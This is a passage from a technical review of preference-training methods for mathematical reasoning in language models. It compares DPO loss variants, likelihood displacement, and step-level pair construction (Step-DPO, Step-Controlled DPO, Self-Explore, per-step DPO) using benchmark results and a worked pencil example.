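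Their explanation starts from the fact that the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. As a rejected solution becomes very unlikely, its term in the gradient grows relative to the chosen solution's, and training turns into unlearning the rejected solution. Samples from the current model start out reasonably likely, so the two terms are closer in size, and a small learning rate keeps them close for longer. This explanation is plausible but untested.

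*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) offers some support. It reports that DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model made chosen solutions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The training used about 68,000 pairs, many of them close to what the model itself would write. This result and the low-scoring groups in Razin and colleagues' test contradict an argument, cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, that DPO inevitably makes chosen outputs less likely.

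### Changing the loss

To compare the variants in a common notation, let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected solutions relative to the reference model, so that $\Delta = r_w - r_l$. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be each solution's log-probability under the policy divided by its length in tokens. The last column applies each loss to the opening example, assuming that both solutions have 60 tokens.

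| Method | Loss | Training data | Reference model | Loss before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(r_w - r_l))$ | Pairs | Yes | 0.693 → 0.096 |
| DPO with NLL | $-\log\sigma(\beta(r_w - r_l)) - \alpha s_w$ | Pairs | Yes | 1.360 → 0.846 |
| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma(\beta(r_w - r_l - \lambda\max(0, -r_w)))$ | Pairs | Yes | 0.693 → 0.798 |
| IPO | $(r_w - r_l - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | Pairs | Yes | 25 → 324 |
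| KTO | Correct: $\lambda_+\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$; wrong: $\lambda_-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ | Single labelled solutions | Yes | 1.000 → 0.680 |
| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_w - s_l) - \gamma)$ | Pairs | No | 0.677 → 0.021 |
| ORPO | $-s_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | Pairs | No | 1.327 → 1.159 |

The example uses $\beta = 0.1$, except for SimPO, where $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.3$. It sets $\alpha$ to 1, $\lambda$ to 5 for DPO-Positive and 1 for ORPO, and both KTO weights to 1. Each KTO figure is the sum of the losses for the two solutions, with $z_0$ set to 0.

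The NLL term directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen solution, but it does not rule out displacement. In the example, the combined loss still falls from 1.360 to 0.846. It would fall further, to 0.679, if the log-probabilities moved to −35 and −60 instead, so the term at least makes that outcome preferable.

*Smaug* proposes a remedy called DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen solution becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. If the chosen, correct solution's log-probability has fallen by 5 and its gap over the rejected solution in the DPO loss is 23, a penalty with $\lambda = 5$ subtracts 25 and reduces the gap to −2. This raises the loss, so training would push the correct solution's probability back up.

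Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes it as a way to prevent overfitting when preferences are deterministic, as they are when a checker supplies the labels. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, so the loss rises in the example because the gap of 23 exceeds the target. But log-probabilities of −45 and −52 would give a loss of zero, even though both solutions have become less likely. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

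KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) is named after the psychologists whose prospect theory inspired it. It uses a label for each solution instead of pairs, and its loss compares the solution's change in log-probability $r$ with a baseline $z_0$, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. All eight pencil solutions would enter the training set once each. Problems with only correct or only wrong samples can also contribute, which makes KTO useful when problems with both are scarce. In the example, the correct solution's loss rises from 0.5 to 0.62, but the total still falls because the wrong solution's loss drops to 0.06.

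Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected solutions and sets a target margin of $\gamma$ between them. Averaging stops a long solution from dominating just because it has more tokens. SimPO also drops the reference model, which saves memory and computation. It does not protect against displacement, and its loss falls even more steeply than DPO's in the example.

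Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. The first term of its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen solution. The second term widens the gap between the log-odds of the chosen and rejected solutions. These log-odds are $o = \log\frac{e^s}{1-e^s}$, where $e^s$ is a solution's average token probability. Like SimPO, ORPO needs no reference model.

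### How the variants perform on reasoning tasks

Oh and colleagues trained three models on the same eight sampled solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8% | 43.6% | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 40.8% | 45.7% | 29.0% |
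| DPO | 47.9% | 45.6% | 29.7% |
| DPO with NLL | 45.3% | 45.7% | 29.5% |
| DPO-Positive | 44.9% | 47.2% | 25.0% |
| KTO | 46.2% | 46.4% | 29.3% |

No variant beats plain DPO on all three models. DPO-Positive is the best variant on the mathematics-specialised Qwen model and the worst on Llama, where it loses more than four points. The starting model matters far more than the choice among these losses. DPO adds nine points to Qwen3-4B-Base and almost nothing to the Llama model, which was already instruction-tuned.

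KTO's results elsewhere are similar. Xiong and colleagues trained models on mathematics with a code interpreter for three rounds. With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, their version of KTO scored 49.5% on MATH and their version of DPO scored 51.2%. The two tied at 54.5% with the newer Gemma 2. Lee and colleagues dropped KTO from most of their experiments because DPO consistently did better in early tests. KTO's main advantage is therefore its looser data requirement.

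Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of SimPO and ORPO with DPO, in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on between 1,100 and 1,600 pairs of its own solutions, using a much larger reward model to pick the highest-scoring correct and wrong solutions. With ordinary sampling, SimPO reached 80.7% on GSM8K, while DPO and ORPO both reached 77.6%. On 500 MATH problems, DPO reached 52.2%, ORPO 51.8% and SimPO 50.8%, but the standard error of each figure is about 2.2 points. *MDPO* (2025) reports that SimPO beat plain DPO on both benchmarks.

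Dokmeci and colleagues report the best results from five passes through the data and several settings, which makes an unstable method look better than it is. When they built the pairs with a light tree search, SimPO's best score on MATH was 50.6%, but its average over the five passes was 24.2%. The learning rate that ORPO's inventors recommended, $8 \times 10^{-6}$, damaged the model, and the rates that worked were at least 16 times lower.

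The way the preference pairs were built affected accuracy about as much as the choice of loss. The best results came from pairs built by asking the model for five different approaches to a problem and then having it solve the problem with each one. With these pairs, SimPO reached 83.2% on GSM8K, DPO 81.2% and ORPO 77.2%, a range of 6 points. SimPO's best scores varied by a similar amount, 5.6 points, across the four ways of building pairs. Dokmeci and colleagues conclude that data quality matters more than the algorithm, but these GSM8K results are not enough to show that.

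Plain DPO can also reduce accuracy, as it did on both GSM8K and MATH for three of the four models shown in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025). One of them fell from 88.3% to 27.3% on GSM8K. Xiong and colleagues found DPO very sensitive to the learning rate, so a drop that large may reflect the training settings as much as the DPO loss.

### Does preventing displacement improve accuracy?

Some evidence suggests that moderate displacement does little harm. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) introduces SquaredDPO, a loss that lowers the probability of chosen outputs less than DPO does. The difference was consistent and grew during training, but accuracy was largely the same as with DPO, slightly better on programming and worse on science and technology questions.

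Severe displacement over long training is more worrying. Oh and colleagues studied a simple method without pairs, which maximises the average of

$$R \cdot \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. The probabilities of correct and wrong solutions fell together, and at around 14,000 steps accuracy dropped sharply. The factor $\pi_\theta^{1/|y|}$ also weights each solution's gradient, so a wrong solution loses influence as it becomes less likely. By then, training may already have damaged the text it shares with correct solutions.

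Their remedy, future policy approximation (FPA), reduces the weight earlier. It takes the model's current scores for the next token, adds $\lambda$ times their change since the reference model, and uses the resulting probabilities as weights. Suppose a token in a wrong solution has only one alternative, and its probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. With $\lambda = 2$, the extrapolated probability is 0.23, so the push against the token weakens before its actual probability falls that far.

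FPA kept the probabilities of correct solutions much steadier. It also raised average accuracy on the seven benchmarks to 51.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base, 49.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 30.9% for the Llama model, the highest average for each model in the comparison. Most of the benefit came from the weights on wrong solutions. Halving the penalty for every wrong solution didn't help, so the timing of the reduction seems to matter. Because FPA changes more than displacement, its success doesn't show that every fall in a correct solution's probability lowers accuracy.

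### The disagreement over the NLL term

Pang and colleagues found the NLL term essential, since leaving it out lowered the GSM8K score by 11 points in the first round. But Xiong and colleagues found that adding it made their best model worse.

Xiong and colleagues adapted DPO to solutions that contain text the model didn't write. Their models solved problems by writing Python code, reading the interpreter's output and continuing, for up to six turns. Their multi-turn version, M-DPO, adds up the log-ratios of the model's own turns and leaves out the interpreter's output. The derivation requires the interpreter to give the same output whenever it runs the same code after the same history. The 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 model started at 77.5% on GSM8K and 46.1% on MATH, and three rounds of M-DPO brought it to 83.9% and 51.2%. Ordinary DPO, which treats the interpreter's output as if the model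 had written it, reached 81.7% and 48.9%.

Adding the NLL term to M-DPO reduced the results to 81.7% and 49.5%. Xiong and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a model that had received only 100 steps of supervised fine-tuning, just enough to learn to use Python. For this model, adding the term raised M-DPO's results after one round from 57.8% to 61.0% on GSM8K and from 27.9% to 30.1% on MATH.

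| | Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | Xiong and colleagues, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-70B-chat | Gemma-1.1-it-7B |
| Earlier fine-tuning on similar problems | None in the main experiment | Three passes through 510,000 solutions by another model |
| Tools | None | Python interpreter |
| Learning rate | $7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Training per round | Up to 5,000 steps of 16 pairs | Best model usually after 150 to 600 steps of 32 pairs |
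| Effect of the NLL term on GSM8K | +11.3 points after one round | −2.2 points after up to three rounds |

Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the model has already learned. A model with little training on similar problems still benefits from imitating correct solutions, which the NLL term trains it to do. A well-trained model gains little from more imitation, and the NLL term narrows the range of solutions the model writes, so it has less to learn from in later rounds. Tool use can't be the main reason, because their two comparisons gave opposite results even though both used Python.

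Their experiments fit this explanation but don't isolate it. The NLL term helped in a comparison that lasted one round and hurt in one that lasted up to three. The best model trained with the term came from the second round. The second-round model trained without it scored 82.5% on GSM8K and 49.7% on MATH, only 0.8 and 0.2 points higher. Most of the gap therefore comes from the third round, which helped only the model trained without the term. This supports the idea that the NLL term reduces variety, but it is little evidence on whether the term harms a well-trained model in a single round.

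Pang and colleagues' results also pose a problem for the explanation. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen solutions before starting DPO, and the NLL term still made a difference of almost 13 points. Their fine-tuning was far lighter than Xiong and colleagues', so the model may still have had much to learn. But the length of DPO training probably also matters. Pang and colleagues used a higher learning rate and allowed up to 80,000 pair updates per round, while Xiong and colleagues' best models usually appeared within about 19,000. Displacement can do more damage when training is longer and faster, which leaves more for the NLL term to prevent.

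Displacement alone doesn't predict which model will be better. In the third round of Xiong and colleagues' main experiment, the model trained without the NLL term was more accurate than the one trained with it, even though its average log-probability for chosen solutions was lower (−166 compared with −126).

Oh and colleagues' newer results show that the term is not always essential. On Qwen3-4B-Base, adding it raised accuracy on GSM8K from 85.1% to 88.6% but reduced it on 500 MATH problems from 69.4% to 64.7%, even though all the training problems came from MATH.

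## Step-level pairs built around the first wrong step

Changing the DPO loss still leaves only one label for each whole solution. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps, and DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the wrong ones. This is the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which parts of a long sequence caused its success or failure.

Suppose one of the wrong pencil solutions has four steps:

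1. The school has 14 × 12 = 168 pencils.
2. It gives 5 pencils to each of 23 pupils.
3. That makes 23 × 5 = 105 pencils.
4. So 168 − 105 = 63 pencils are left.

The only mistake is the multiplication in step 3. Step 4 subtracts correctly but uses the wrong result from step 3, so the answer can't be right. The solution's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, and DPO pushes every term down with the same weight. If the steps are equally long, three quarters of the push falls on steps that contain no mistake of their own.

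If both solutions share an opening word for word, the increase in its probability from the chosen solution cancels the decrease from the rejected one. The two don't cancel if the chosen solution starts with 23 × 5 instead, or if its opening is worded differently. Across many pairs, correct openings also appear in chosen solutions, which offsets some of the harm, but the training signal stays noisy. Step-level preferences reduce the noise by comparing two continuations of the same partial solution.

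### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built each pair around the first mistake in a failed solution:

1. Start the model's answer with "Let's think step by step. Step 1:", so that it numbers its steps, and keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. Have GPT-4 or a person check the steps in order until the first wrong one, step $k$.
3. Go back to the $k-1$ correct steps and sample several new continuations from the model.
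4. Keep the continuations that reach the known answer. The next step of one of these becomes the chosen step, and the original step $k$ becomes the rejected one.

In the pencil solution, $k$ is 3. The shared beginning is the first two steps, the chosen step is "23 × 5 = 115" and the rejected step is "23 × 5 = 105". A continuation can reach the right answer through a faulty step, so GPT-4 or a person may also need to check the chosen steps.

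Let $h$ be the shared beginning, $s_w$ the chosen step and $s_l$ the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,h)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,h)}\right)\right]$$

The shared beginning $h$ appears only as context, so the loss doesn't push its probability in either direction. The loss also excludes everything after step $k$. Ordinary DPO would give the same loss on two texts that both begin with $h$ and stop after step $k$, because the log-probability of $h$ cancels. *Full-Step-DPO*, which presents a later method that weights every step, therefore rightly describes Step-DPO as closer to a way of constructing data than to a new loss.

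Stopping after one step also leaves less shared text after the point where the two solutions differ, and *Smaug* attributes falling probabilities to that shared text. Likelihood displacement can still occur, because the loss still depends only on the gap between the two steps' log-probabilities.

The two steps in a pair can differ in more than correctness. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, the task is to find the smallest positive $x$ for which $x + 4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder on division by 12. The model correctly reaches −2505, but in the rejected step it adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15. The chosen step instead divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. The pair therefore favours a different, longer method as well as correct arithmetic, even though adding a multiple of 12 was a valid approach.

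### How much Step-DPO improves accuracy

Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs. They fine-tuned several models on 299,000 solutions generated by DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, and then applied Step-DPO.

| Starting model | MATH before | MATH after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8% | 55.8% | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen1.5-32B, fine-tuned | 54.9% | 56.9% | 90.0% | 90.9% |
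| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 56.9% | 59.5% | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7% | 64.7% | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4% | 70.8% | 92.4% | 94.0% |

With 5,000 test problems, the standard error of each MATH score is about 0.7 points. The largest fine-tuned models gain clearly more than that, but the 7-billion-parameter model does not. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused potential after fine-tuning.

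The Step-DPO paper also compared step pairs with whole-solution pairs, using 5,000 of each. Plain DPO on whole-solution pairs raised the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model's MATH score by 0.8 points, and Step-DPO on step pairs raised it by 2.4. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.2 points with DPO and 1.0 with Step-DPO.

Step-DPO is not pure self-training because GPT-4 or a person decides where the mistake is, although the model writes both steps in each pair. Mohsin and colleagues ran a version that replaces GPT-4 or the person with a process reward model, whose labels depend on whether completions sampled from a step reach the right answer.

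Lai and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 should write the corrections too. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.1% on MATH with GPT-4's corrections and 55.8% when the chosen steps came from its own continuations. They attribute the difference to the very low probability the model initially gives GPT-4's wording, which is hard to raise through training. The difference is only about one standard error and comes from a single model, but it is consistent with Singh and colleagues' finding that a model learned more from model-written solutions than from human ones.

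Two later papers re-tested Step-DPO as a baseline for their own methods and found smaller benefits. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Step-DPO changed MATH scores by −0.8 to +1.2 points on four models and GSM8K scores by +0.1 to +1.9, but it avoided the large losses that plain DPO caused in the same tests. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), its average gain over seven models was 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K.

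Some of these models were trained on Lai and colleagues' published pairs, which record other models' mistakes, so pairs built from their own mistakes might have helped them more. None had over 14 billion parameters, so the re-tests are not evidence for or against the 3-point gain at 72 billion. For small models, it is realistic to expect a gain of about one point on MATH.

Step-level contrast has also helped outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching documents, with a process reward model judging each step. DPO on pairs of steps gave exactly the right answer 34.5% of the time on average. KTO, which uses the same steps without pairing them, scored 28.0%, lower than training only to imitate the chosen steps. On MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts, imitation scored 11.3% and DPO 12.5%.

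*CPL* (2024) accepts that pairs built around the first error may have more accurate labels, but argues that they explore too little of the space of possible solutions. The pairs also go out of date as the model trains, because it stops making some of the mistakes they record. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) periodically refreshes the pairs to address this. It also splits each step into a short description of the plan and the detailed working, and trains a separate set of parameters for each.

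### Step-Controlled DPO

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, avoided using an annotator by starting from a correct solution. They kept its first few steps and made the model continue from there until it reached a wrong answer. Any mistake responsible for the wrong answer must come after the steps they kept.

Lu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to produce mistakes. A sharp, sustained increase sometimes produced garbled text, from which a model learns nothing about reasoning, so they started each continuation at 1.1 and added 0.05 per step, up to 1.4. The loss covers both solutions from the point where they diverge and treats the shared steps as context. They mixed these pairs with ordinary whole-solution pairs so that training would also shape the general form of a solution.

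The method assumes that every step of the original solution is correct. Lu and colleagues discarded solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", then checked 87 of the remaining solutions by hand and found that only two of their 369 steps were wrong.

The mistake can come anywhere after the cut. Suppose the method keeps the first two steps of the pencil problem and the continuation reads "23 × 5 = 115, so 168 − 115 = 43". Only the subtraction is wrong, but the multiplication is also in the rejected half. If the chosen solution words the multiplication identically, the training effects on it cancel. Otherwise, training lowers the probability of a correct step. High temperatures also produce mistakes that the model would rarely make in normal use, whereas Step-DPO starts from mistakes the model made at its ordinary settings.

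Lu and colleagues compared the method with DPO on about the same number of pairs, so that extra data couldn't explain the gains. Each cell shows accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH.

| Starting model | Before | DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by Lu and colleagues | 76.8% / 43.2% | 79.0% / 45.7% | 80.1% / 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7% / 28.2% | 81.4% / 29.0% | 81.7% / 29.3% |
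| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1% / 39.3% | 78.3% / 41.1% | 80.4% / 43.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, fine-tuned | 86.4% / 55.8% | 88.2% / 57.5% | 88.5% / 58.1% |

Step-Controlled DPO scored higher in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. Lu and colleagues give no error bars, citing the cost of repeated training, and half the differences are below 1 point. The advantage on MathCoder is partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO scored higher there when trained on less data (79.2% and 42.9%). The consistent direction of the differences still suggests a small real benefit.

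Lu and colleagues also checked whether training taught the model which tokens were wrong. They coloured each token of several wrong solutions by its implicit reward, which is negative if training made the token less likely. One solution misread "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4). That expression stood out in the colouring for the model trained with Step-Controlled DPO, but not for the model trained with ordinary DPO.

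The pictures illustrate the intended effect but are weak evidence for it. They show a few chosen examples, with no count of how often each model identifies the mistake. The captions also describe darker tokens as having a higher reward. That would mean the highlighted mistakes had become more likely, so the colour scale is presumably reversed.

### What counts as a step and as a mistake

Both methods need solutions that divide naturally into steps. Lai and colleagues use numbered steps, while Lu and colleagues use either alternating blocks of text and code or steps of plain text. Lu and colleagues found that their method was not very effective on solutions written entirely in code. Mohsin and colleagues trained their step annotator only on solutions written in an explicit step-by-step style, because these had the clearest step boundaries.

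Step size also matters. If one step contains the whole calculation, a step pair is the same as a whole-solution pair, and if each step is only a few words long, many chosen and rejected steps will differ only in phrasing.

Locating the first error is less useful when a model corrects itself, as reasoning models now often do in solutions thousands of tokens long. A solution to the pencil problem might say "23 × 5 = 105. Wait, that should be 115", then add 115 to 168 and answer 283. The first error is the multiplication, which the model has already corrected, but the answer is wrong because the two numbers should not have been added. Step-DPO would train against the multiplication error instead of the addition.

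*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to methods for labelling the training data of process reward models, because these methods tend to assume that every step after the first mistake is wrong. Its labels distinguish steps that carry a mistake forward from later steps that the mistake no longer affects. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) deals with the opposite case of a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly. It uses a language model to read the later reasoning and mark a step as incorrect if that reasoning corrects it. Either kind of label could help choose better step pairs for long solutions, but both depend on another model's judgement.

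Step-level methods can treat an unusual but valid step as wrong. A solution to the pencil problem could divide the 168 pencils by 5 to find that they would supply 33.6 pupils, subtract the 23 actual pupils, and multiply the remaining 10.6 by 5 to get 53. An annotator expecting the usual method might reject the division. In Step-Controlled DPO, a high-temperature continuation might begin with this division and fail later, and the loss would penalise the whole continuation, including the valid step. The chosen steps also come mostly from approaches the model already favours, so repeated training could narrow the range of methods it uses.

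### Step pairs that teach self-correction

Step-DPO trains a model to avoid mistakes but not to recover from them. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* adds training in recovery with a method called Self-Fix Step-DPO (SFS-DPO). The model trains first on Lai and colleagues' pairs, then on 8,416 new pairs whose shared beginning includes the wrong step.

| Method | Shared beginning | Chosen | Rejected |
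|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Steps 1 and 2 | "23 × 5 = 115" | "23 × 5 = 105" |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Steps 1 and 2 | "23 × 5 = 115, 168 − 115 = 53" | "23 × 5 = 105, 168 − 105 = 63" |
| SFS-DPO, second stage | Steps 1 and 2, then "23 × 5 = 105" | "There is a mistake. 23 × 5 = 115" | "168 − 105 = 63" |

The second stage uses the same form of loss as Step-DPO. The wrong step appears only in the context, so the loss doesn't directly train the model to write it, whereas imitating the whole corrected text would. The chosen text joins a stock phrase, such as "There is a mistake", to the correct step from the original pair. In a variant, GPT-4o also writes an explanation of the error, which goes between the phrase and the correct step.

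The data for both stages come from pairs for which GPT-4 or people located the mistakes, although the paper describes the version without explanations as teacher-free.

Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, SFS-DPO raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. Step-DPO alone produced most of the MATH gain, and learning to self-correct added about 0.2 points there and 0.4 on GSM8K. SFS-DPO beat Step-DPO in 11 of the 14 comparisons, and six of those differences were statistically significant. GPT-4o's explanations added about another 0.2 points on each benchmark.

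The benefit was larger on 272 undergraduate science problems, where SFS-DPO beat Step-DPO by an average of 2.5 points. Much of that average came from two models, which gained 5 and 8 points. The second stage also involves more training, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from self-correction.

The order of training made a bigger difference. Without the Step-DPO stage, a fine-tuned Qwen2-7B model scored 53.1% on MATH, down from 53.9% before any preference training. With both stages, it reached 55.6%. Mixing the two kinds of pairs in one stage gave 53.3% on MATH and reduced GSM8K accuracy from 87.6% to 84.1%. A model probably needs to be reasonably good at writing correct steps before it benefits from practice at repairing wrong ones.

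Flagging more wrong steps did not lead to higher accuracy when the paper compared SFS-DPO with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model trained with SFS-DPO flagged 33% of its wrong steps, compared with 50% for LEMMA and 55% for S²R, but it scored highest on MATH, at 51.0%. LEMMA scored 48.5% and S²R 48.7%, both below the original model's 50.4%.

False alarms could explain the difference. In one example, the model trained with LEMMA worked out the correct total of 330 passes in a football drill, then doubted it and settled on 165. SFS-DPO might cause false alarms too, because every shared beginning in its second stage ends in a mistake, and no pair rewards the model for leaving a correct step alone.

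## Step-level preferences from rollouts and search trees

Step-DPO relies on GPT-4 or a person to find the mistake in a failed solution. Sampling can also find it. If the model usually reaches the right answer when it continues from just before a step, and usually fails when it continues from just after it, the step is probably bad.

### Valuing a step by sampling

A rollout here is a completion that the model samples from a partial solution. The value $V(h)$ of a partial solution $h$ is the probability that a rollout from it reaches the correct answer, and the advantage of a step $s$ is the change it makes to that value:

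$$A(h, s) = V(h, s) - V(h)$$

To estimate each value, a program samples $m$ rollouts and counts the share that succeed.

Take the pencil solution that computes 23 × 5 as 105. Suppose that 6 of 8 rollouts from just before this step reach 53, but only 1 of 8 from just after it does, because the model rarely rechecks the product. The estimated values are 0.75 and 0.125, so the step's advantage is −0.625. Its standard error is

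$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{8} + \frac{0.125 \times 0.875}{8}} \approx 0.19$$

The step is almost certainly harmful, but the true drop could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1. A fall from 6 successes to 4 would give a change of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.23, and could easily be due to chance. Picking the largest drop among ten steps makes the problem worse, because the most extreme of ten noisy estimates is probably partly due to chance.

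The sampling also takes a lot of compute. Suppose a solution has 10 steps of 50 tokens each. A rollout from after step 1 writes nine more steps, and a rollout from after step 9 writes one, so one rollout from each of the nine points adds up to 45 steps, or 2,250 tokens. Eight rollouts from each point use 18,000 tokens, enough to write 36 complete solutions. In general, for a solution with $K$ equal steps, $m$ rollouts from each point use $m(K-1)/2$ times as many tokens as the solution itself.

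*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) classifies step labels by whether they measure a step's correctness or its value. A valid step, such as dividing the 168 pencils by 5, has a low value if the model can't continue from 33.6 pupils, while a wrong product has a high value if the model reliably catches the error. Value is arguably the better guide for training because it measures what this particular model can do with the step, but value labels go out of date as the model changes.

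### Self-Explore

In *Self-Explore*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used rollouts instead of an annotator. They sampled 100 solutions per problem and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. The model then wrote four completions from each step of each wrong solution. They called the first step from which all four failed the "first pit" and used it as the rejected text. The chosen text was a complete correct continuation from just before the pit. They discarded wrong solutions that had no pit.

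Four rollouts give only a rough test of a step. A step with a true value of 0.3 will fail all four 24% of the time, so on a hard problem the method can reject a sound step. Using 32 rollouts per step moved the average pit on MATH from step 1.9 to step 3.1, but the scores of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fell slightly, from 71.0% to 70.1% on GSM8K and from 17.5% to 17.1% on MATH. Hwang and colleagues suggest that it is better to avoid a step from which the model can recover but rarely does.

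The way they cut the pairs mattered more. All four versions below start from the same fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B.

| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution | Whole wrong solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Next step only | First pit only | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Full correct continuation | First pit and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Full correct continuation | First pit only (Self-Explore) | 78.5% | 37.7% |

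The second row has the same form as Step-DPO and gains only about a point over whole-solution pairs. Most of the benefit comes from combining a long chosen text with a short rejected one. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to not penalising later steps that may be correct. The difference in length may also help, because Razin and colleagues' CHES score predicts less displacement when the rejected text is shorter.

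Hwang and colleagues also tried generating the rollouts with other models, on a smaller set of 5,800 pairs. Mistral scored 68.5% on GSM8K with its own rollouts and 66.8% with those of DeepSeekMath, which is much better at solving the problems. It scored 69.1% when GPT-4 located the errors directly and wrote the corrections. These differences are small for a test of 1,319 questions, but they fit the earlier evidence that models learn more easily from text close to their own.

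### What incorrect solutions are worth

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) measured how many extra training problems would give the same benefit as training on a model's own solutions. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, each with a solution. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B and Llama-2-7B on increasing amounts of this data. They then kept the problems fixed and added solutions that the fine-tuned model had written.

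They began with correct solutions only, sampling 100 per problem and keeping up to four. Training on these worked as well as training on the stronger models' solutions to about twice as many problems. Variety explains only part of the gain, since training on one self-written solution per problem still beat training on one from the stronger models by more than a point. The pretrained model already gave self-written solutions a higher probability, so fitting them required less memorisation.

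Adding more correct solutions to the same problems eventually stopped helping, and on GSM8K it increased the error rate. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to spurious steps, which are wrong or irrelevant steps in a solution that still ends correctly. In one example, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet. The solution computes 100 × 2 = 200, never uses the result, and still reaches the right answer. Training on this solution makes the model more likely to repeat the unnecessary doubling, which could cause an error on another problem. To test this explanation, they inserted steps that usually led to failure into correct solutions. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the model that had generated the steps.

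Their remedy, per-step DPO, adapts Self-Explore. For each problem, they took eight wrong solutions, estimated the value of every step, and used the text up to and including the lowest-value step as the rejected text. They defined value as the chance that at least one of five rollouts succeeds, so success rates of 0.75 and 0.125 become values of about 1.00 and 0.49. A step therefore gets a low value only if the model hardly ever recovers from it.

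Per-step DPO performed as well as fine-tuning did with about eight times as many problems. It also raised the accuracy of the model trained on spurious steps by more than 6 points. DPO on ordinary pairs of whole solutions didn't improve on the fine-tuned model, even after Setlur and colleagues tuned $\beta$. On MATH, they reduced the error further by also truncating correct solutions at low-value steps and using the truncated solutions as rejected responses.

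An eightfold gain in data reduces the error rate by much less than a factor of eight. In the fine-tuning runs, the error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. Eight times the data therefore multiplies the error rate by 0.73 on GSM8K and by 0.90 on MATH, where an error rate of 60% would become 54%. The eightfold figure includes only the problems that the stronger models supplied, not the compute used for the rollouts.

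### Why advantages should help

Setlur and colleagues prove that, for a particular distribution of step pairs, DPO has the same best policy as this objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\sum_i \log \pi(s_i \mid x, h_i)\, e^{A(h_i, s_i)/\beta}\right]$$

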